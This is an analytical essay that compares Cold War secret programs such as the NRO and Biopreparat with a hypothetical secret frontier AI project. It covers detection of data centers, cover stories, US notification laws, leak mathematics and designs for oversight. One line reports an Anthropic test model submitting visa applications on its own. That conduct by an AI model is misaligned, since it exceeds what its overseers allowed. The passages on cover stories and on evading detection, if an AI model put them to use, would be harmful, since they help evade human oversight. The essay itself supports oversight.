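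The government has been somewhat more open about the most famous underwater operation of the period. In August 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine with the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the businessman Howard Hughes pretended to own for commercial research. Newspapers exposed the operation in 1975. The CIA eventually released a chronological account, but The Moscow Times' *CIA Admits Cold War Salvage of Soviet Nuclear Sub* points out that people had known about the project for decades and that the account did not specify what the ship recovered. Bennett (2024) asks whether the ship was part of a much larger underwater reconnaissance effort and concludes that historians still cannot answer the question.

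### What separates long secrecy from short

The table counts from each organization's founding, or from the first launch in Misty's case.

| Organization | People involved | Who found out first | Years until the public could know | Years until acknowledgement | Reason for acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRO | 86,000 with some access in 1973 | Unclear; the press named it in 1971 | 9 | 31 | Budget, Congress and military users |
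| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at its peak | Soviet intelligence | 3 | 3 | Use of the bomb |
| NSA | Thousands | Unclear | 5 at most | About 5 | Unclear |
| MI6 | Not public at the time | Unclear; a former officer described it in 1932 | About 23 | Nearly 83 | Open-government policy and planned law |
| Biopreparat's weapons work | Several thousand to 40,000 in the network | Britain, from a defector in 1989 | About 18 | About 18 | New government, under foreign pressure |
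| Misty | Unknown | Amateur observers | Under 1 for the satellite, 12 for the program | None known | None |
| NURO | Probably dozens in the office itself | Unclear; a book named it in 1998 | 29 | None known | None |

Size alone explains little about how long an organization stayed hidden. Biopreparat probably employed thousands of people, yet it hid its purpose for much longer than the NRO hid its name. The NRO and NURO are more comparable, because the CIA helped set up both during the Cold War and a senior Pentagon civilian headed each. NURO was far smaller and went about three times as long without being mentioned in print, but it also worked under the sea, where there was less for outsiders to see.

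Strict laws and wartime discipline can keep large numbers of people quiet. The best example is Ultra, the Allied operation to break German codes in the Second World War. NSA historians credit its thousands of participants with keeping it secret until 1974, nearly thirty years after the war, when a former British air force officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published a memoir. Such discipline did not keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project or stop Biopreparat's staff from leaving the country.

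The law seems to have made less difference to whether people learned that an organization existed. In 1931 Herbert Yardley published a best-selling book about the American codebreaking bureau he had run in the 1920s, and a loophole in the espionage law protected him from prosecution. A year later Mackenzie published his memoir in Britain, where the law allowed prosecution, and he was convicted. Both organizations became known, although Mackenzie's conviction may have discouraged other British officers from writing.

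A civilian front helps most when an organization has buildings, suppliers and staff that people would otherwise wonder about. Biopreparat's front lasted about fifteen years because it did real medical work. Corona's Discoverer story had little real research behind it and lasted three years. A front would have helped Misty less, because its designers had to hide an object in the sky from people who had no reason to accept an official explanation.

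An organization is also harder to hide when more people use its product. The NRO's growing number of military users helped end its official secrecy. MI6 could give its reports to a small group of ministers and officials. Biopreparat's weapons had no users in peacetime, and most of the officers who would have planned a war apparently did not know about them. The Manhattan Project had very few users until August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan.

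Adversaries discovered several of these secrets but kept them from the public. The Soviet Union did this with the atomic bomb, as did Britain and the United States with Biopreparat for more than two years. Governments that learn secrets through spies or defectors have their own reasons to say nothing. Amateur satellite observers, who had no such reasons, published what they found. A government can also maintain an official denial after an adversary reveals the secret. Philby's memoir served Moscow's interests when it was published in 1968, but Britain did not acknowledge MI6 for another 24 years.

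These conditions mostly affect how long the public remains unaware. Acknowledgement seems to depend more on whether officials need something they cannot get while staying silent. Truman wanted Japan to surrender, Major wanted to put MI6 on a legal footing, and the NRO's leaders wanted to defend their budget and work more closely with the armed forces. Nobody in the American government seems to have had an equally strong reason to acknowledge NURO. This pattern is only plausible, because there are so few cases and most of them combine several of these conditions.

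### The organizations nobody has found

The table includes only organizations that have been revealed, because nobody can list the ones that are still hidden. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often governments hide an organization permanently.

Suppose governments created twenty secret organizations, of which ten came to light after an average of fifteen years and ten were never discovered. A historian would find ten cases and might conclude that such secrets last about fifteen years. The historian would find the same ten cases if governments had created only those ten, so the sample can't show whether every secret comes out or only half do.

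A list made in 2026 also makes recent secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because it omits organizations that are still hidden. An organization founded in 2010 can appear only if its secret lasted sixteen years or less, so one that will stay hidden for thirty years is missing.

The known cases still show what is possible. The Soviet government hid the purpose of Biopreparat, a network of thousands of people, for about fifteen years, and the British government refused to acknowledge MI6 for decades after the public had learned of it. But we can't estimate from them the odds that another government could do the same.

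Very large organizations are probably somewhat harder to hide, since more people, money and buildings leave more evidence, but a very large secret can still last for decades. According to NSA, most historians of the Second World War thought by the 1970s that almost all the major facts were available. Then Winterbotham's book revealed that the Allies had been reading German codes on a huge scale, and historians had to reconsider much of the war.

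The Soviet biological weapons program shows the same problem within a single case. Historians know about Biopreparat mainly because some of its scientists defected or later spoke to interviewers. They know much less about the military side. Zilinskas reports that the program's documents from the time remain classified and that none of the military officers and officials who ran it has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. *Nuclear blindness* listed questions that were still open nearly a decade after Pasechnik's defection, including what had happened to the Defense Ministry's facilities, which Western experts had been unable to visit.

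## What an organization running frontier AI would have to hide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of training and running them. In 2026, companies that advertise this work do most of what is known. A government that wanted a secret AI project could hide any of four things, some much more easily than others.

The largest secret is a whole organization with its own managers, staff, money and computers. The NRO is a precedent, since American officials hid its existence from 1961 to 1992. A government could instead hide one unit inside a publicly known organization. The CIA's satellite office, Program B, was such a unit, since the public knew about the CIA but not about its part in the NRO.

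A known organization can also hide a particular model, or something the model can do. The KH-11 satellite's ability to send back pictures almost immediately was this kind of secret. AI companies test models before releasing them, and outsiders sometimes learn about an unreleased model because something goes wrong. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the first case before the US government's new AI task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

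The government may also know more than the public about a company's newest model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing some frontier models. Developers are to give the government access 30 days before releasing these models to any other organization, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar work. Officials could therefore keep the test results secret long after the model went on sale.

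Finally, a government can hide how it uses a well-known company's model. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), Trump signed a memorandum the same month telling national security agencies to develop, buy and use AI faster for intelligence and warfare. The policy is public, but agencies can classify individual uses. Similarly, Eastman Kodak was well known in the 1970s, but its work for the NRO was secret.

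A secret model or a secret use of one may need no new buildings, because the company already has a public reason to own the computers. Outsiders could identify every large data center and still miss the secret model or its use. Physical evidence matters much more for a hidden organization or a hidden unit that needs its own computers.

### The NRO and a national AI project

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published with the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large an American national AI project could become. They imagined that the government would start the project, pool private companies' computing resources and spend the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. They did not specify how secret the project would be.

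The project could have computing power equal to about 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit of computing power. By the end of 2027, it could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

| | The NRO | A project on Berg and Ho's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Offices under other names, ground stations, and rocket launches that anyone nearby could see | Very large data centers |
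| Electricity | Played no known part in exposing it | 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use |
| Equipment | Specialized satellites, built in small numbers | The equivalent of 27 million H100 chips |
| Money | Over $5 billion a year in 1992, by press estimates | $122 billion to $244 billion a year |
| Suppliers | Lockheed, Kodak and other contractors | Mainly Nvidia, with builders and power companies |
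| Users | Hundreds of people in 1960, many thousands by 1973 | Few or many, depending on its purpose |

Prices have more than doubled since 1992, but even after adjusting for inflation, the AI project would cost at least ten times as much each year as the NRO did then.

A secret project could be much smaller and still be near the frontier. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, is one of the largest in the world. Epoch AI projects that it will have the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s when complete and will have cost $58 billion. That is about eleven years of spending at the NRO's 1992 budget, or about five years after adjusting for inflation.

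The commercial AI boom would make spending on this scale less conspicuous. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US economic output at its peak, and Apollo 0.8 percent. In the first three months of 2026, American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In 1960 only the government was buying reconnaissance satellites, but a government buying AI chips today would be one of several large customers.

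The largest quantities of chips would still be hard to obtain secretly. Berg and Ho reach their figure of 27 million by assuming that the project takes over much of the AI hardware in the United States, including chips that companies already own or expect to buy, and those companies would notice. A government could use the Defense Production Act to move its orders ahead of other customers', but every customer whose order was delayed would learn that something had taken priority. The Manhattan Project had a similar power and kept its secret, but only for three years and during wartime.

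Berg and Ho's electricity figure may also understate how visible the project would be. They assume that chips will keep becoming more efficient and run at 40 percent utilization. If the project needed as much power per unit of computing as Epoch AI forecasts for Colossus 2, it would require about 23 gigawatts of capacity.

An AI project could control its number of users more easily than anything else it would have to hide. The NRO's growing number of military users helped end its secrecy, and a model that helped soldiers plan operations might gain users in the same way. But a few people could use a model for codebreaking or weapons research and pass on only the results, which might not reveal that a new model had produced them. Such a project could have fewer users than the NRO, even though it would need far more money and equipment.

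### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers and estimates how much power their computers can draw. Its September 2026 ranking put Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had overtaken it by November, at about 1,037 megawatts. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a larger site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

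The researchers first look for possible sites in company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. They then study each site using satellite pictures, building permits, company disclosures and sometimes drone or thermal images. If they know what chips a site has, they multiply the number of chips by the server power needed per chip. Otherwise they often estimate the power from the cooling equipment, which is visible from above because it releases heat outdoors. The chip method is more reliable, but the researchers can't always get the numbers it requires.

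About 80 percent of the time, their estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For Colossus 2, the range is roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. That is precise enough to show that a site is enormous, but not always which of two sites is larger.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what the method can reveal and where it is limited. Epoch AI identified the site and its chips, and estimated that it had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. But on 6 November 2026 Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's computing power from 89,000 H100 equivalents to 81,000 and added a second type of chip to its list.

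Epoch AI usually starts with information that someone has made public, so this record does not show how well the method would work against a hidden project. For Colossus 2, its sources include a newspaper profile, a chip count that Elon Musk announced, a local utility's statement about power requests, and the papers SpaceX filed before selling shares. A secret organization would try to keep such information private, so researchers would have to rely more on photographs and permits.

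In September 2026 Epoch AI said its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The remaining 56 percent is not evidence of secret projects, since smaller sites are harder to find and the researchers were still adding to the database. But a site could exist without appearing in it.

The answer also depends on where someone looks, as one site's electricity use shows. If Colossus 2's computers drew 946 megawatts continuously for a year, they would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Cooling and other equipment could raise the total to about 11.6 terawatt-hours, based on the ratio of 1.4 that Epoch AI applies to peak demand at such sites. New York City uses about 50 terawatt-hours a year by Berg and Ho's figures, so this one building complex would use between a sixth and a quarter as much as the city.

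Data centers worldwide use much more electricity. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing alone draws tens of gigawatts. Even 20 gigawatts would amount to 175 terawatt-hours a year. Colossus 2 at full load would account for no more than 7 percent of that, and for a smaller share of the electricity used by all data centers, which also run websites and store files.

One more site of this size might not stand out in world figures, which are only estimates. But the local power company would know about it, and so would the people who approved its permits and built its power lines. Most of them would not need to know what the computers were for, just as people near Vandenberg could watch a rocket take off without knowing that it carried a camera.

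### A visible site with a false purpose

Corona's launches were visible, so its managers described them as research flights. The NRO built its headquarters under Rockwell's name, which is closer to hiding a data center.

A false purpose might work better for a data center than it did for Corona. The Discoverer story needed staged evidence because the Air Force had no large research program of the kind the story described. Many companies do build large data centers, and a photograph can't show what the chips inside are computing. Epoch AI notes that one site may run many jobs at once or have several users. The buildings and cooling equipment would look much the same whether the chips were training a secret model or answering customers' questions. Biopreparat had the same advantage, since it could use similar equipment to make vaccines and weapons.

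A cover could largely solve the problem that a data center is too big to hide, but it would be less useful for explaining who was paying. Commercial sites normally have customers, lenders and investors, so competitors and the financial press would ask questions about one that cost tens of billions of dollars but had no obvious customers. The NRO's headquarters caused a scandal even though it cost a tiny fraction of that.

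To stay at the frontier, a project would also have to keep growing. The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. A data center's cover story might become less believable over time, as Discoverer's did, if the site kept growing faster than its supposed business.

Foreign governments would be harder to mislead than the public because they have spies and their own satellites, which may reveal more than the pictures Epoch AI can buy. If so, the secrecy would be much like the NRO's after 1973, when the main adversary knew a good deal and the government declined to comment.

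If a well-known company owned the site and ran the computers as a cover, the government might only have to hide a unit inside the company, or its own use of the company's model, rather than a separate organization. Either arrangement would require fewer new buildings and suppliers than a second NRO, but the company's staff could also leak the secret.

### What American law requires

American law allows the government to run programs whose existence is secret, but it limits who can create them and requires officials to tell some members of Congress about them.

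Under the executive order on classified information, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, or their principal deputies can create a special access program, unless the President authorizes someone else. The DNI creates the programs that protect intelligence sources and methods. A law must require the program, or the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. The official must also review the program every year and keep the number of people with regular access reasonably small. The order doesn't set a maximum, but tens of thousands of cleared staff would be hard to describe as reasonably small.

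Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, the Defense Department must notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses of Congress and wait 30 days before starting a special access program. Unless circumstances are exceptional, it must also give the committees 14 days' notice before it declassifies information about a program and makes it public. Congress would therefore normally learn of a plan to acknowledge a secret Pentagon AI program two weeks before the public learned of the program.

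The Secretary of Defense can leave details out of the reports to these committees if he decides that including them would harm national security. He must then give the details, and his reasons for withholding them, to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee. FAS describes these "waived" programs as the most sensitive kind and says only eight senior members may learn about them. The law seems slightly stricter, because it does not list the notice required before a program starts among the things the Secretary can waive.

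The rules for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, are clearer on this point. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code lets the agency's head waive the notice and the 30-day wait, but the head must still inform the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee.

Intelligence agencies have their own version, called controlled access programs, some of which are also unacknowledged. A law for the 2022 fiscal year requires the head of an intelligence agency to notify Congress in advance about such programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*.

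In March 2022 Congress also passed a rule, elsewhere in *Title 50*, for the parts of the government that the other special access laws leave out. It covers special access programs and "any similar sensitive program", including one that the President orders. Officials must notify the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader, then wait 30 days. They can't spend money on the program until they have briefed these four leaders.

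A President who set up a secret AI organization outside the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might therefore have to tell only four members of Congress. This is still more than the law clearly required when Charyk and Bissell began running the NRO. None of these rules requires the government to tell the public. They also apply only to federal programs, so they would not require a company that trained a secret model with its own money to notify anyone.

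The budget would be a bigger obstacle for a very large project. A few leaders can keep a program's purpose secret, but all of Congress votes on the money. The NRO's billions fit inside the Defense Department's budget. If a project cost $122 billion a year, many more members would wonder what the money was for.

### The AI bodies the government has announced

The American government has publicly announced all of its known AI organizations, including the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to use AI in scientific research.

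Several newer bodies have "super intelligence" in their names, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force's announced job is to coordinate policy, although having the country's top intelligence official in charge might suggest a secret project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the task force will not be an AI research laboratory.

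On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan. One of its leaders, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is to build a system for AI companies to report security breaches and other problems.

In early December, the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) described a meeting between AI companies and American officials. The companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee was to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they were keeping to the voluntary agreement they had signed in September. If the auditors see unreleased models, more outsiders will know about them, but the audits would not necessarily reveal a separate government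 project.

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's main purpose as coordinating investigations and prosecutions that involve AI. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and web address, according to *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that quotes the Pentagon's press release.

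We can't tell from these announcements whether the government also has an AI organization that it has not announced. In 1970, a list of the government's public space organizations would have included NASA and the Air Force but not the NRO, which was already nine years old.

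## How long an AI project's people could keep it secret, and whether they should

Even if a government could explain away a secret AI project's data centers and budget, it would still depend on the project's staff to keep quiet. Any of them might talk to a reporter, sell documents to a foreign government or mention the project by mistake. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how soon such a leak happens. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but his calculation also applies to real secrets.

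### A formula for leaks

Grimes assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance of exposing it each year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If the number of people who know stays constant, the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

- *N* is the number of people who know.
- *p* is the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year, so (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them keep quiet for that year.
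- φ (phi) is therefore the chance of at least one leak in a year. Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year.
- e^(−φt) is the chance of no leak in *t* years, where *e* is a mathematical constant of about 2.718.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unreliable forensic testing at the FBI. In each case he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it happened. The table uses the lowest of the three values, about four in a million, which came from PRISM, a program that involved 30,000 people and stayed secret for six years.

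| People who know | Chance of exposure within 10 years | Within 31 years | Years until exposure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 18.3% | 46.6% | 34 |
| 30,000 | 68.5% | 97.2% | 6 |

The press first mentioned the NRO nine years and four months after its founding. Over that period, the formula gives a 17 percent chance of exposure if 5,000 people know the secret, 50 percent if about 19,000 do, and 66 percent if 30,000 do. The NRO's record is therefore unremarkable if about 19,000 people knew its name in the 1960s, but nobody has published how many did.

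The results depend heavily on *p*. The FBI case, which involved 500 people over six years, gives a value 60 times as high as the PRISM case. At that value, a secret known to 5,000 people would have an even chance of coming out within one year instead of 34. Grimes deliberately kept the PRISM value low by counting the NSA's entire staff, although he thought far fewer people knew about the program. If only 3,000 did, *p* would be ten times as high.

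The formula also overestimates how long secrets shared by very many people will last. Because φ can never exceed 1, exposure takes at least about three years to become 95 percent likely under the formula, however many people know.

Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) fixed a mistake in the original paper. He had multiplied φ by time, which works only if φ is constant. When people who know a secret die, φ falls, so the formula has to add up its changing values over time. The original version implied that the chance that a secret had leaked could fall as insiders died, which is impossible because nobody can undo a leak. The figures above are unaffected because they assume a constant number of people.

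A more serious weakness is that Grimes, like anyone who studies hidden organizations, could use only secrets that came out. He accepted that this might make *p* too high, but thought his cautious assumptions outweighed it, because even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate also came out, so it doesn't answer the objection. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique of his paper, raises the same objection about covert operations in general.

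If a second agency of 30,000 people had kept a program like PRISM secret for thirty years, counting both agencies would give one leak in 1.08 million person-years instead of one in 180,000, and the estimated leak rate would be one-sixth as high. Leaving out such an agency makes the estimate of *p* too high, while the inflated staff numbers make it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

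Grimes's formula also covers only the first leak. He assumes that one leak ruins the conspiracy, which makes sense for a hoax like a faked moon landing, which fails once people know it was faked. But the NRO kept working, and stayed officially secret, for more than two decades after the press first named it. A government could likewise refuse to comment on a leak about an AI project.

### A secret kept for months

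Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that an AI company could probably hide a major advance for some months. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task.

Kokotajlo guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new capability after achieving it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to try to wait longer, while they used the system to build better ones. They would fear a public backlash, faster competition and the government shutting the project down.

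Only a few internal teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would need to know about the project. AI systems could help keep this group small by doing research that would otherwise require briefing more people. Kokotajlo expected AGI research to involve fewer people than Dragonfly and Maven, two earlier secret projects at Google.

Grimes's formula supports the claim about months. If 200 people knew, the chance of exposure within a year would be about 5 percent, even at the high leak rate from the FBI case. Over 31 years, the chance would be 77 percent at that rate but 2.5 percent at the PRISM rate, so the formula gives no useful estimate for periods of decades.

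Companies also have reasons to announce their best systems, since they need customers and investors. In May 2026, Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that Anthropic had called its Mythos model too powerful to release to the public, so the company disclosed the model's existence even while withholding it. Kokotajlo's estimate concerns the months before a company says anything, so this example doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that not every company will want to prolong that period.

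Kokotajlo also conceded that he would be wrong if AGI required training that is hard to conceal, such as learning from millions of conversations with customers.

### From months to decades

People trying to keep an AI project secret for decades would face competition that the NRO did not face in its early years. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's best publicly available one on many tests (Harris and Harris, *America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025). OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's answers (AI Frontiers, *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025).

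Rivals could not distill a secret model without access to its answers, but they could steal it or make the same advances themselves. The project would then lose its lead, though its existence might remain officially secret, as the NRO's did long after the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites.

A project would have to keep hiring to keep its lead. Leading AI researchers have public careers and, according to Harris and Harris, often recruit through social networks that outsiders can see. Colleagues and competitors would probably notice if dozens of well-known researchers left for jobs they could not describe.

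Some engineers would refuse to move to an isolated site for a secret AI project. During the Second World War, scientists and their families moved to Los Alamos and accepted tight control over their contact with outsiders. But Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in "rural North Dakota" would join a startup instead.

A hidden unit inside a known company could avoid much of this. Its researchers could truthfully name their employer, as NRO staff on loan from the Air Force did. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that the strictest security rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Automation could make those groups even smaller.

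An AI project's staff may be harder to keep quiet than the NRO's were, because some AI researchers think their industry's work could be catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

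In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, publicly agreed with him and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported responses from some members of Congress who rarely took part in debates about AI. In December, the podcast host Rob Wiblin named Coxon's resignation and a series of hacks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the two events that had done most to build support in Congress for action on AI.

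These people criticized publicly known companies, and none revealed a hidden project. Their actions show that some researchers will defy an employer despite serious personal consequences, but not how many would break the law to expose a classified program. Harris and Harris offer more direct evidence of leaks. They say they were receiving updates on companies' confidential training work as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers, and that such leaks were still extremely common in 2025.

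A government project could choose staff who were better at keeping secrets and threaten them with prosecution, but the pressure to speak could grow as its systems became more powerful. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes leaks as a "memoryless" process, meaning that the chance of a leak next year does not depend on what has already happened. That may have been roughly true of the NRO, whose staff did much the same kind of work for decades, but it would not be true of a project whose researchers became more frightened with each new model.

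Researchers who want to report a danger have little legal protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, but the risks described in the 2024 letter were not yet illegal. California passed an AI safety law with whistleblower protections in 2025, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified.

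A federal bill introduced in May 2025 would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Stronger protection might make leaks to the press less likely, since worried staff would have a safer way to report their concerns.

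### The security case for a closed project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, which studies AI and national security. They spent a year investigating how a government-backed US project could build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers at leading AI companies and former intelligence officers.

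Harris and Harris concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, faster American research could help China as much as the United States. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could run the model without paying to develop it. They add that an expert could pass on some methods in a ten-minute conversation and save the recipient billions of dollars.

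They therefore want new data centers far from cities, thorough background checks, and continuous monitoring of staff, possibly including searches of their phones and laptops. They accept that this would slow the work and drive some researchers away. Vetting would be especially hard because, by one estimate cited in AI Frontiers, nearly half of top AI researchers originally came from China.

Much of the report's evidence comes from unnamed sources, and parts of it are blacked out, so readers can't check how far Chinese spying has gone. The report also cites some public cases, including a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms. Those cases justify better security even if spies haven't penetrated every company.

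Harris and Harris do not propose hiding the project's existence. They say that its energy use would reveal it to adversaries and that everyone they consulted agreed. They also want the United States to commit publicly to democratic oversight, partly to win support from other countries. They argue for protecting the project's models, methods, staff and sites, as the CIA protects its operations. That argument gives little support for creating an organization that the government refuses to admit exists.

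A single government project might also have a safety advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that it could set one standard for pausing dangerous work without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Foreign competition could still pressure it not to pause. She takes no position on whether the government should create such a project.

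### What outsiders could no longer check

Kokotajlo thinks building AGI in secret would be dangerous because too few people could look for mistakes. He expects a few dozen specialists to judge whether the system is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide what to do about their warnings. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak the secret.

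He compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not. Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to have equally serious disputes with much less science to settle them.

Kokotajlo's second objection is that secrecy would concentrate power. The people in charge could use the system to take over the government, or for smaller ends such as avoiding punishment for reckless decisions. Telling the President might not help. Kokotajlo thinks that if company leaders had already persuaded the President that the project had to stay secret from China, the President would treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

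Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race between AI developers. He now believes developers are already racing about as hard as they can and that China would find out about an American AGI project anyway. He wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal systems and their arguments that those systems are safe. Employees could criticize these arguments in public, and at least ten thousand outside researchers could test the models under close monitoring, while the weights stayed secret.

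Defenders of tighter security could reply that people can know about a project without knowing how to copy it. Ten thousand outside testers would give foreign spies many more people to recruit. According to AI Frontiers, there is no reliable way to ensure that nobody can extract sensitive information from a model connected to the internet.

Kokotajlo accepts that openness would help some bad actors learn things sooner, but thinks project leaders would exaggerate the harm. He also argues that publishing the case for a system's safety would do little to help a rival build one faster. The objection that openness helps bad actors and rivals is therefore much stronger against giving thousands of testers access than against publishing scores and safety arguments, which would reveal far less.

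Harris and Harris share much of his worry about power. They warn that a single official could end up with more power than any leader in history, but they also think that security requires a small group to control the project. They propose building checks into the project from the start.

### Cleared overseers

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how internal checks might work. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to block major decisions, such as training a new model or giving one access to more systems. At set stages, the technical staff would have to show the board that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority would have to agree. One team would audit the project, and another would estimate its risks separately from the people managing those risks.

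Any technical worker could stop a training run, though longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. For other disputes, she recommends a procedure like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews technical objections. A representative could speak for an objector who wanted to remain anonymous.

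Harris and Harris similarly want overseers to speak directly and constantly with the researchers. They report that some AI companies use their policy staff to filter what the government hears.

This arrangement would let independent people stop dangerous work without making its methods public. A board and its staff would add far fewer potential leaks than Kokotajlo's ten thousand testers, but they would still have to learn enough to judge the work for themselves. The NRO's headquarters shows how oversight can fail when they don't, since its total cost surprised a Senate committee that had received the details in pieces.

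Binding powers and technical expertise would make the board stronger than that committee was. But if the President or project leaders overruled it, its members could not take a classified dispute to the public. Staff who reported a danger would also face legal uncertainty. Existing law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to prove before an AI system has done harm. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff should be protected if they reasonably believe their report would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

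Lawmakers have started to create a similar role for outsiders at private AI companies. In July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed that auditors accredited by the Commerce Department conduct independent security audits of the developers of the most powerful models. In September, California became the first state to regulate how independent auditors evaluate AI products. An auditor can inspect confidential work without publishing it, but the value of the inspection depends on what the company must show the auditor.

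Wiblin also wants Congress to use its powers, and suggests making employees of leading AI companies say under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. Members could not question employees of a project they had never heard of, and under the 2022 notification rule a President might have to tell only four members about it.
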